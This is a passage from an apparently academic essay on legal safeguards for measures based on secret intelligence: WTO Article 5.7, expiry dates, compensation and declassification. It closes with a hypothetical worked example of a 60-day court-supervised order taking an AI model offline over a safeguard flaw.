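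Japan argued that Article 5.7 protected its rule anyway. The Appellate Body ruled that a country must meet all four conditions, and that Japan had failed the last two. The information Japan had gathered did not address whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. Finding out would have been relatively easy, so Japan should have reviewed the rule within the roughly four years since the agreement took effect. The Appellate Body didn't set a fixed deadline, because a reasonable time depends on the measure and on how hard it is to get the missing information.

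Prevost (2005) calls the conditions in Article 5.7 rigorous but realistic. They would suit secret intelligence fairly well, because a government can tell a judge what it has done to test a warning without naming the source. The government must look for better evidence but doesn't have to find it, so it could comply even if its only source were an informant it couldn't reach. A government could abuse this by claiming that better evidence is always hard to get, which is a good reason to add a fixed end date.

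### Expiry dates, compensation and declassification

An expiry date forces officials to justify keeping a control, but renewal can become routine. From 2005, Parliament had to renew Britain's system of control orders on terrorism suspects every year, and it did so until it replaced the system in 2011. Expiry dates work better if officials must present new evidence for each renewal, or at least explain what they have done to test the old evidence since the last renewal.

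Compensation makes a government bear some of the costs it imposes. Airlines received none for the 2006 liquids ban, so their losses did not appear in any department's budget. If a government paid only when the intelligence proved wrong, officials could save money by never admitting a mistake. It could instead pay for every day a control lasts beyond a short initial period, whether or not the threat was real. This might discourage some justified controls, but if a government won't pay $10 million a day to prevent an attack, it may doubt its own estimate of the danger.

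Scheduled declassification lets people judge the decision later. Jeremy Bentham argued that publicity eventually stops doing harm while its benefits continue, but he conceded that defence and foreign affairs might need secrecy indefinitely. Sagar adds that the executive controls the release. In 2001, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due to become public, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold earlier presidents' papers. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain information about Bush's father.

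A sensible schedule for later disclosure would release the estimated probability and the reasoning first and protect the source for longer. An official who wanted to postpone a release would need approval from someone outside the agency. Ouseley opposes publishing secret judgments later, even once they are harmless, because the losing side might try to reopen the case and the benefit would not justify the effort. But justice sometimes requires reopening a case, as when Fred Korematsu used wartime documents to clear his name after about forty years.

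### An illustration: a 60-day order against an AI model

The following case is hypothetical, and no government uses the procedure it describes. Intelligence officials believe that a foreign group is using a flaw in an AI model's safeguards to attack hospitals. The government orders the developer to take the model offline for up to 60 days.

| | Who checks | What the government has to prove | What the developer gets or has to provide |
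|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A judge with access to the secret file | That it has reasonable grounds and can't safely wait for a hearing | It gets a summary of the threat and a confidential description of the flaw |
| Day 14 | The same judge, with a special advocate and cleared engineers | That the threat is likely enough to justify the cost of continuing | It provides its records and tests of any repair, and answers the summary |
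| Day 60 | A different judge, with an assessment from an ally that has its own evidence or has tested the model | That a new order is justified, using evidence gathered since day 14 | It gets its model back unless the government succeeds |

The government has the burden of proof throughout, but it has to prove more as time passes. On day 1 it has to state in writing how likely it thinks the threat is and what would change its mind. The developer has to produce only the facts that no one else has, and if it hides them, the judge may assume they are unfavourable to it.

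Suppose the order costs $10 million a day. If the threat is real, the model would do $100 million of damage a day, and taking it offline would prevent half of that damage, or $50 million. The order is then worth its cost if the probability of the threat is above 10 / 50, or 20 percent. The judge on day 1 might reasonably accept an official's estimate of 30 percent.

By day 14 the developer has repaired the safeguards, and the engineers find that the repair removes three quarters of the danger. The order would now prevent only $12.5 million of damage a day. The intelligence may be as good as before, but it now justifies the order only if the officials are at least 80 percent confident in it. Ending the order that day saves $460 million over the remaining 46 days.

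If the engineers instead found that the repair didn't work, the threshold would stay at 20 percent, and the judge could continue the order unless the special advocate had cast serious doubt on the evidence. A two-week deadline is ambitious, since British closed cases take much longer. It would be realistic only if the advocate and engineers already had security clearance and were on call. If they weren't ready in time, the government would have to pay the developer from day 15.

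The order expires automatically on day 60. To get another, officials have to show what they have learned since day 14, not just resubmit the old file with a new date. If the informant has gone silent, they can still use the model's records, tests of the repair and reports from hospitals. The government publishes the cost and the judge's decision when the order ends, and the original probability estimate a year later unless a judge agrees to a delay.
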